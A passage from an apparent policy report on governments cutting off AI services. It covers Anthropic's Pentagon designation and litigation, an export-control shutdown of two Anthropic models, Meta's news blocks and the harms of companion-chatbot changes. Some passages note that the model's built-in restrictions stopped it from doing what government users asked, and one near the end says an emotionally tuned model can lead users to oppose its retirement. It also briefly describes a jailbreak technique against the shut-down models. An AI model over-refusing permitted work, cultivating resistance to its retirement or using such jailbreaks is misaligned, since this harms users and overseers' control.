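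An order to retrain Claude would be even harder to defend. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and the same Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform. In March 2020, President Trump used the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which car makers do not normally produce. The government could cite that as a precedent, but General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make individual researchers stay and do the work.

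The Act could therefore help keep an American AI service running for a hospital system or a power grid, if the president wanted to use it and the company still had staff and computers. State regulators and foreign governments cannot invoke it. A priority order also would not give an insolvent supplier the money it needs to operate.

### Six months for the Pentagon, hours for other agencies

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences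 if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

Neither man named a law that obliged Anthropic to continue its service, and they did not need one, since Amodei had already offered an orderly handover. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers later pointed out that it was odd for the Pentagon to require Claude for up to six more months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

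Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products. The department allowed itself this long even though Hegseth had boasted of having many other suppliers and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Many civilian agencies moved far faster. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude. On 2 March, after making that decision,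 it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The California court described harm to Anthropic and government contractors, not to the work of these agencies. One business partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a rival model, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations described cancelled contracts and disrupted workflows, and said that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. These are a litigant's forecasts of its own losses, and are little evidence of how much losing Claude hurt those who had relied on it.

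### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function.

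In California, Judge Lin suspended the president's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misused section 3252. She also found that that section did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

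The case under the broader law had the opposite result. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law required no bad motive and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

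The courts also differed over whether Anthropic could cut off the military. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

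The California court had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The installed copy does not change, Anthropic cannot see what users type into it, and a new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud companies before it replaces the old one. The D.C. Circuit majority considered future versions, which Anthropic shapes through training, because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority also noted several occasions on which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the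 problem.

Both courts may be right about the technology. A developer cannot suddenly shut down a copy of a model that a customer runs itself, but the customer still depends on the developer for the next version. That dependence would exist with any supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models whose workings users cannot inspect. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, it would still have to trust the new supplier.

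The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Michael said in September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government may also contest the California judgment. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected an appeal.

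### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to a company chronology that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it.

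At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government export-control directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

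Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company went further than the directive required because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. OpenAI had been able to block Italy in 2023 because an internet address roughly indicates where a user is, but it does not indicate the user's nationality. Under the directive, a French engineer in Boston counted as a foreign national, while an American in Paris did not.

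Business customers made the problem worse because many reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic may know which company is paying without knowing which employee or customer is behind a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that US export law can treat a foreign employee's use of controlled technology inside the United States as an export. A company could therefore break the rules through an internal tool or automated agent that passed requests to Fable 5 without anyone choosing the model. The law firm describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available).

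The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic said the directive contained no details and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It understood that the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

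Anthropic also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. The company conceded that someone probably would eventually, but argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would halt all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone.

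Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the weakness, and the government did not publish its evidence. If the company's description was accurate, the directive was far out of proportion to the danger. It is harder to judge whether officials had reason to fear something worse. Anthropic later added safeguards against the technique, which Amazon researchers had found, but it may have done so only to get its models back.

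On 26 June the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

In return for lifting the restrictions, the government got several commitments from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms of a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised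 to give federal authorities early access to new models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

As in Italy, stopping the service produced commitments within weeks. But the US government had an advantage over the Italian regulator, because Anthropic could escape an Italian order by leaving Italy, whereas the US directive applied to the models everywhere. Bove suggests that Anthropic was also under pressure because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it could not easily do while the government might switch off its products at any moment.

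### How much notice users had

| | Claude at federal agencies | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to Anthropic | Months of negotiation, then a three-day ultimatum | A directive with immediate effect |
| Time for users to switch | Up to six months at the Pentagon, but hours or days at many civilian agencies | None |
| What users could turn to | Rival models | Older Claude models and rival models |
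| Length of the interruption | Continuing at the Pentagon under the 2018 law | Nearly 19 days |

Anthropic may have had some informal warning in June. Bove cites a report in *Politico* that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Customers would not have known about those requests and had no chance to prepare.

The best argument for acting without notice is that a public warning about a jailbreak also alerts attackers, who could use the model heavily until the deadline. This argument applies to a dangerous flaw in a live model but not to a disagreement over contract terms, where the Pentagon also claimed urgency. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified denying Anthropic a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it, and that any fault in the original notice was harmless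 because the company later made its case and lost.

In June, Anthropic said governments should be able to block a model under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals since then would give a court or an agency such a power. A statute could still allow immediate action in an emergency. It could require officials to give the company their evidence within days, let an independent body review it, and make the order lapse unless they renewed it. Users would benefit most from a further requirement that officials consider who depends on the model and whether a narrower order would be enough. The June directive applied to only two of Anthropic's models, but its nationality test made it much broader in practice.

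### What the June shutdown cost

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, stayed available throughout. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so for most customers the replacement was the model they had used the week before, and switching probably took them little time. Greenberg Traurig warned that software set to adopt the newest model automatically might fail, and advised companies to check their data-handling rules, promises to customers and testing procedures before sending work to a substitute.

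Users of the more restricted Mythos line had more to lose. In April Anthropic had begun giving selected organisations an earlier Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and government agencies were among its users. Organisations that wanted Mythos 5 for the same purpose lost a tool that Opus 4.8 may not have matched. Access partly returned on 26 June, but this favoured American organisations, so defenders elsewhere had to wait longer.

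There is little evidence of harm from the shutdown. The start-up Legion sued over it and allied governments sought exemptions, but neither fact establishes how much harm the shutdown caused. Greenberg Traurig warned of disruption without estimating its size, and Bove's account of the models' return gives no figure for users' losses. Politicians expressed alarm about dependence on America, but their comments are not evidence of damage.

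The effect of losing access would be difficult to measure well. Kreitmeir and Raschky were able to compare Italian programmers with programmers in countries that kept ChatGPT, but in June every country lost Fable 5 on the same evening. A researcher could compare firms that had adopted Fable 5 with firms that had not, though the early adopters were probably unusual in other ways. A researcher could also compare organisations during the few days when only some had Mythos 5, but the government chose those organisations for reasons that would distort the result.

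The UK Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the British government, has asked for an estimate of the cost of losing frontier models. To be useful to a regulator, the estimate would need to give separate figures for losses of different scope and duration. Losing one company's newest models for three weeks, as happened in June, is a nuisance for most users. Losing everything that company sells would force them to change supplier. If the US government cut off every American model, many of the obvious replacements would also be unavailable.

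The third case is plausible. In the same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners and delayed the full public launch. At that point, a foreign bank with contracts at both companies could not have used the newest model from either, although older models still worked.

### National AI capacity as a response

Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI. A government could build national capacity in several ways, with very different costs. It could fund a domestic company to build frontier models, pay a foreign developer for the right to run a copy of its model on local computers, or keep a model with published weights ready as a fallback.

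The Pentagon dispute provides some evidence for the second and third options. Anthropic could not switch off the copy of Claude running on the Pentagon's systems, but it controlled access to Fable 5, so it was able to disable that model for everyone at once. A health service with a working copy on computers in its own country would have time to find a replacement if the supplier left. If the model were American, though, the licence would have to remain valid under US export controls, and the supplier might have to stop providing updates and repairs.

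A fallback only has to do the essential work well enough until a proper replacement is ready, so it does not have to match the best model. In the earlier invented example, where the harm was $5 million a day, a fallback that cut switching time from 120 days to 30 would save $450 million each time the service stopped. If the chance of a stoppage was 5% a year, the fallback would be worth $22.5 million a year. That might pay for regular testing and some reserved computing power, but it is not nearly enough to pay for a company that trains frontier models. If a country would instead lose $500 million a day, with the same odds and time saved, the fallback would be worth $2.25 billion a year, which is why the Cabinet Office's question matters.

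Besides cost, another difficulty is that domestic computers may still use chips that the United States controls, so a hostile US government could block expansion and repairs even if it could not turn off machines already running. A stored model also becomes outdated. Years later, it may still be adequate for summarising medical notes, but not for defending a network against attackers with newer AI.

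A national AI company would also create a new version of the problem it was meant to solve. The regulator would have more power over it, because its staff, computers and main customers would be in the country, making it hard to leave. But ministers who had spent billions on it might not want the regulator to enforce a costly safety rule, especially if hospitals and public offices relied on it. The company could then win concessions by warning that it might fail. Publicly owned computing power that can run models from several developers avoids some of this problem, since the government can replace the model and keep the machines.

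## Meta's news blocking in Canada and Australia

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has twice carried out a threat to remove news from its platforms. In Australia in 2021, the block lasted about eight days and ended after the government agreed to amend its bill. In Canada, the block began in August 2023 and was still in place in November 2026. Google also made threats in both countries, but it kept operating there and paid for news.

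### Two laws on paying for news

Publishers in both countries had lost much of their advertising income to online platforms, yet they needed Google and Facebook to reach readers, so they had little power to demand payment. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force from March 2021, lets the treasurer "designate" a platform, which must then negotiate with news businesses over payment. If the talks fail, each side makes a final offer and a panel picks one. An extreme offer will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, used the same kind of arbitration.

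Neither country's law required platforms to carry news, and only platforms that carried it had to bargain. The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) explains that a platform that removed all news would have nothing to negotiate about.

Google objected to paying for links and to the lack of a limit on arbitration awards. Facebook argued that it already benefited publishers, because they posted their articles voluntarily and gained readers from it. AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) reports that Meta still makes this argument.

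In Australia, Google made the larger threat. In January 2021 its local managing director told a Senate committee that the company would have "no real choice" but to withdraw its search engine from the country. About 95% of Australian searches went through Google, but switching to another search engine takes seconds, and Microsoft publicly offered to expand Bing and accept the code. Google did not withdraw, and by mid-February it was signing deals with large publishers.

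### Eight days in Australia

On 18 February 2021 Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news from anywhere in the world, and stopped users in other countries from seeing Australian news. The block also emptied the pages of the Bureau of Meteorology, state health departments, emergency services, charities and domestic violence services, a few days before Australia began vaccinating people against Covid-19.

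Facebook said it had not meant to block these pages and quickly restored many of them. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that whistleblowers had accused the company of deliberately blocking too many pages to pressure Parliament. The company denied this. Either way, a regulator who had prepared only for the loss of news would have underestimated the harm.

The government and Facebook announced an agreement on 23 February, Parliament passed the amended law two days later, and news returned on 26 February. Under the amendments, the treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it under the code, and had to give it a month's notice. Platforms and publishers also had to try mediation before arbitration. A platform could now hope to avoid the code by signing enough deals of its own choosing.

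The treasurer designated neither company, but the deals followed. A 2022 government review counted more than 30, including 13 by Meta, and judged that they were highly unlikely to have happened without the code. The Australian Treasury cites press estimates that the deals were worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, with about A$70 million from Meta. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check these figures. If they are roughly right, the block freed Meta from the risk of arbitration, but Meta still paid tens of millions of dollars a year.

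That lasted for about three years. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The treasurer could then have designated the company, but Meta could have responded by removing news again.

### Why Google settled in Canada and Meta did not

In June 2023 Meta and Google said they would remove news in Canada because of the new Online News Act. Meta began on 1 August and finished by 9 August. Google reached a settlement with the government in November, before the Act took effect in December. It pays C$100 million a year, which the Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent body, distributes to news organisations. In return the government exempted Google from bargaining with each publisher. The arrangement runs until 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) on MediaPolicy.ca, a blog sharply critical of Meta.

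Canadian officials had estimated that the draft rules would cost Google C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million. Google's bill was therefore about 40% below the government's estimate, and it was fixed instead of open-ended.

Direct revenue from news does not explain why the companies chose differently. Google said that in 2019 it made only about A$10 million in Australia from advertisements beside news-related searches. Meta has said that news makes up less than 3% of what people see in their Facebook feeds. Both companies gave these figures while fighting laws of this kind, and the figures omit indirect value, such as the time people spend on Facebook after opening it for the headlines.

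A better explanation is that Google needs news to make its main product work. If someone searches for an evacuation order or an election result and Google cannot show it, they may try Bing. They may then also use Bing to search for hotels and insurance, the searches advertisers pay most for. A Facebook user may not notice that news is missing, because the feed shows other posts instead.

Carrying out the threat also cost Meta little, because it gave up only its profit from news and kept the rest of its Canadian business. If that profit was less than C$62 million a year, blocking news saved Meta money, even before it considered other governments that might copy the Act. Meta was clearly considering them, since in May 2023 it had threatened to remove news in California over a similar bill.

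Early evidence suggested that Canadians would keep using Facebook without news, as Meta had expected. In late August 2023 Reuters reported estimates from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, showing almost no change in the number of Canadians using Facebook each day or in the time they spent there. The figures covered only the first few weeks of the block.

### What Canadian news outlets lost

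The main study of the block is *Old News, New Reality* (2024), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group. The researchers identified Canadian news outlets by hand and collected their posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. They compared posts from 26 May to 19 June 2023, before the block, with posts from the same dates in 2024. They also surveyed 1,463 adults in July 2024.

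Outlets' engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell by 85% on Facebook and Instagram and by 43% across all five platforms. It rose by 24% on TikTok, fell by 22% on YouTube and hardly changed on X. Gains on other platforms came to about 600,000 engagements a month, against a net loss of 8.2 million.

Local outlets suffered most. Of 713 active on social media in 2023, 212 were no longer posting on any of the five platforms a year later. Many had only ever had a Facebook account and could not afford to make videos for YouTube or TikTok. Pixel Envy's *Preliminary Findings on the Effects of Meta’s News Ban in Canada* quotes an earlier report by the same group, which found that national outlets lost about 64% of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85%. National outlets probably have more readers abroad, who could still see their posts.

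The outlets, which the Act was supposed to help, were therefore the dependent users, and for many of them the switching time was more than a year. Readers had plenty of alternatives, since every newspaper's website still worked, but the Media Ecosystem Observatory found no sign that they moved to news accounts on other platforms. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, and 70% of Facebook users said they still got news there.

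Some people posted screenshots of articles in place of links, and the number of these screenshots in political discussion groups tripled within four months. Nieman Lab, summarising the earlier report, notes that activity stayed largely stable in 244 political groups and 345 local community groups that had often shared news. Meta could remove publishers' links without losing users' discussion of the news.

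The fall on Meta's own platforms is too large, and its cause too obvious, to doubt. The other findings are weaker:

- The study has no data on visits to outlets' own websites and apps, as Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* complains. It has none on their revenue either, so it cannot say how much money the block cost them.
- An outlet that stopped posting had not necessarily closed, and some of those that did close would have done so anyway, because local newspapers were already failing.
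- The comparison rests on 25 days in each year, with no other country as a control. Wildfire smoke covered much of Ontario and Quebec in early June 2023, which may have made engagement with news unusually high in the earlier period.
- The widely repeated figure of 11 million lost views a day is the researchers' conversion of lost engagement into views, using ratios from American users.

The study also has little data on Meta's own traffic. In the survey, 86% of Canadians said they used Facebook or Instagram at least monthly, but the researchers had no matching figure from before the block and did not measure actual use. Heritage Canada, the department responsible for the Act, partly funds the group.

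### Australia closes the gap

Australia responded by making large platforms pay whether or not they carry any news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). In August 2026 Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge of 2.75% on a platform's digital advertising revenue in Australia. It covers large search and social media services whose corporate group earns more than A$250 million a year from such advertising. The charge applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*.

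A platform can reduce the charge, possibly to zero, by paying publishers. *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a critique by the American technology lobby group CCIA, sets out the terms. Deals count at one and a half times their value, or twice their value if the publisher is small or medium-sized. The platform must make deals with at least eight news groups, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

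Suppose a platform earns A$1 billion from Australian advertising. It would owe the government A$27.5 million, but it could cancel that charge with about A$18.3 million of deals with large publishers or A$13.75 million of deals with small ones. Blocking news would not reduce the charge. To avoid it without such deals, the platform would have to give up most of its Australian users or advertising, which would cost far more than carrying out the threat to block news, as Meta did in 2021.

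Meta has since turned to trade pressure, arguing in June 2026 that the charge would break the trade agreement between Australia and the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). CCIA has asked the US government to prepare a response.

Trade may also decide the Canadian dispute. *Politico*, citing an unnamed official, reported in November 2026 that Canada and Meta had been close to a deal before Canada broke off trade talks with the United States in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective, in exchange for an exemption from the Act. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the culture minister would not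 discuss it. A Meta executive said that month that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) suspects that this statement was a way of applying pressure.

Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator could still find that Meta is subject to the Act because some news continues to circulate on its platforms. According to MediaPolicy.ca, a legal challenge had been pending before the regulator for 290 days by 21 November.

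### Did Canada make a mistake?

Canada arguably misjudged how little Meta needed news. Meta had said it would block news, had already done so in Australia, and could do so without losing users. Canadian publishers got no money from Meta under the Act and lost most of their audience on its platforms. Australia compromised within a week, and its publishers received perhaps A$70 million a year from Meta.

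The argument against giving way is that it teaches a company to repeat the threat. Australia's experience partly supports this. Meta won amendments by blocking news there in 2021, then blocked news in Canada in 2023. In 2024 it stopped renewing its Australian deals, when the Australian government still had no good way to respond to another block. But Meta might have taken these later steps even if Australia had not compromised, because blocking news cost it little.

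A stronger reason for Canada to hold firm was that suspending the Act when Meta left would have removed Google's reason to agree, three months later, to pay C$100 million a year. Nobody has measured the revenue publishers lost through Meta's block, so it is unknown whether Google's payments exceed it. Canada's clearest mistake, which holding firm could not fix, was drafting the Act so that a company could avoid payment by dropping something it could easily do without.

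### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Meta blocked only news, so its service kept running and it kept nearly all of its Canadian income. An AI company can sometimes withdraw only the feature that a rule covers, such as a companion persona or an image generator. But if the rule applies to the underlying model, the company has to withdraw the model and lose the customers who pay for it. Leaving then costs the company more and does far more harm to the hospitals and banks that use the model.

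The news laws were also about money, so the parties could compromise on the amount, as Google and Canada did when they settled on a lower price. Safety tests are harder to compromise on, because a regulator who accepts six of ten may leave out the one that would have found the dangerous fault. Blocking news also ended, at least in principle, the activity that the Canadian Act regulated, whereas withdrawing an AI model from one country does not stop attackers abroad from using it.

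## Companion chatbot users and the changes to Replika and GPT-4o

Some chatbot users are attached to one particular model or character, and an equally capable one can't replace it for them. Canadians who missed news on Facebook, by contrast, could still visit a newspaper's website. Replika removed a feature, ChatGPT a model and Character.AI a group of users. All three services kept operating, but the changes ended what some users regarded as a relationship.

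### Replika and the Italian order

Replika is an app whose users can set up a chatbot as a friend, partner or mentor. Luka, the American company behind it, included erotic role-play in its paid subscription, and roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante saw concrete risks to minors, partly because the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

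Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without announcing the change. Chatbots that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this happened or whether it was permanent, and volunteer moderators on Reddit, a discussion site, posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version. Its chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

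The order applied only in Italy and mainly concerned children, yet adults in every other country lost the feature too. If the order had specified age checks as the remedy, Luka would have had less reason to change the product for adults, though it might still have done so to avoid similar orders elsewhere.

In a second decision in June 2023, the Garante told Luka to improve its privacy policy and age checks, according to Digital Policy Alert. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of EU privacy authorities, lists the breaches, which include using people's data without a valid legal basis and not informing them properly. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, and Luka challenged the fine in court. By the time of the fine, existing users had been able to use their old companions for two years. Every breach concerned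 personal data, so the Garante could decide the case without considering what a sudden change would do to users.

### How Replika users reacted

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to sort them by emotion. Users made about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and those that mentioned refunds from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

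The researchers checked the software by reading some of the posts. Of 100 posts it had labelled as sad, 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Of 100 it had labelled as related to serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly described one, so such automatic counts probably include many false positives.

Posts from before and after a change cannot prove that the change caused the distress, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 8 among users who imagined their companion staying the same and 51 among those who imagined it becoming cold and rejecting them. The second group also valued the product less, which the researchers linked to a sense that the original companion was gone. In another experiment,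 people mourned even when the update made the companion more capable, if it could now be in love with hundreds of other users at once.

In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their chatbot (64 points) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75).

The users in these studies were unusually committed. The forum posts and surveys came from Replika's online communities, and the experiments measured reactions to imagined events. The results are good evidence that some people grieve when a company changes a companion chatbot, but they don't show how many of Replika's millions of users grieved or whether anyone became clinically ill.

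*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers more companies than earlier work, compiling 30 changes that disrupted users' relationships with chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulatory compliance was a reason for 15 of them. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

The researchers then analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of these changes, using unrelated forums to allow for general shifts in mood. After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, although the margin of error includes no rise. After adjusting for earlier trends, the researchers found that the odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that took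 away something the relationship relied on than after other changes. They selected many of the cases because users had complained publicly, so the study probably overstates the effect of a typical product change.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and moved everyone to the new model at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

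OpenAI gave users more warning the second time it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model there on 13 February, 15 days later (OpenAI, 2026). It had already given users controls over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded, and it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is 100,000 people per 100 million users. If it counts people without a subscription, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among people who could choose the model was higher. The figure also measures how many people used the model, but a regulator would need to know how many of them would suffer without it.

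Some users could keep GPT-4o for longer because it remained available through OpenAI's API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people making their own replacements. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end of API access. Someone who could write software, or pay for an app that used the API, therefore had 11 more months with the model, while other subscribers had only the 15 days.

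The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active eight months after OpenAI retired the model. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, describes a proposal that one supporter published on 7 October. The supporter asked OpenAI to release the weights of retired models, but not the training data or methods, so that people could run the models without OpenAI.

Research on these users relies mainly on what protesters wrote. In Lai's sample, only 6% of posts described both an emotional bond with GPT-4o and a practical dependence on it. Many users objected to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 30% concerned people's experience of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and others criticised the notice period, the pace of retirement and the replacements. Both studies count posts, so they can't show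 whether individual users recovered or found a substitute.

### Character.AI's gradual stop

Character.AI lets people talk with artificial characters, many of them created by other users. After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and several lawsuits, it decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported the plan on 29 October 2025. The company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit until chat ended on 25 November. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that they could reread old conversations.

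Users therefore had 27 days' warning and a declining limit. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes the ban as necessary but reports that several users still called it "absolute hell". There is no comparable group of teenagers who lost access overnight, so it is impossible to know whether the gradual approach reduced users' distress.

The design was also less gradual than it appears. A two-hour limit suddenly takes four hours away from a teenager who chats for six hours a day, but doesn't affect one who chats for an hour. A limit based on each person's recent use would have been gentler on the heaviest users, who are likely to be the most attached, but would have exposed them to the chatbot for longer.

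### When attachment is the harm

A safety rule may aim to prevent emotional dependence. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports on a 40-year-old man who died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a Canadian mother's allegations that the chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon, without proper testing. If these claims are right, leaving the product unchanged is dangerous. But the users most at risk from the product may also be hurt most if it suddenly stops. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists as harms both that relationships with chatbots have no natural end and that a company can end them by closing the product.

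A company can argue against enforcement by pointing to real distress among its users and warning that a rule would make it worse. The more dependence its product creates, the stronger this argument becomes. Users may also make this argument on the company's behalf. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Naito considers why companies may keep such models for longer than is technically sensible. OpenAI restored GPT-4o under pressure from users, although no regulator was involved.

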